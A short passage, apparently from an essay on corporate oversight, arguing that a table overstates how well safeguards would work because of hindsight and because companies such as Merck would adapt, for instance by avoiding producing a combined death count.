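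The table overstates how well the safeguards would work, for two reasons. The right safeguard is easy to choose when the documents already show where the finding was blocked, but a board has to choose before it knows. The companies would also have adapted to the safeguards. If Merck's staff had known that any combined count of deaths would go straight to an outside committee, a manager might have made sure that nobody produced one.
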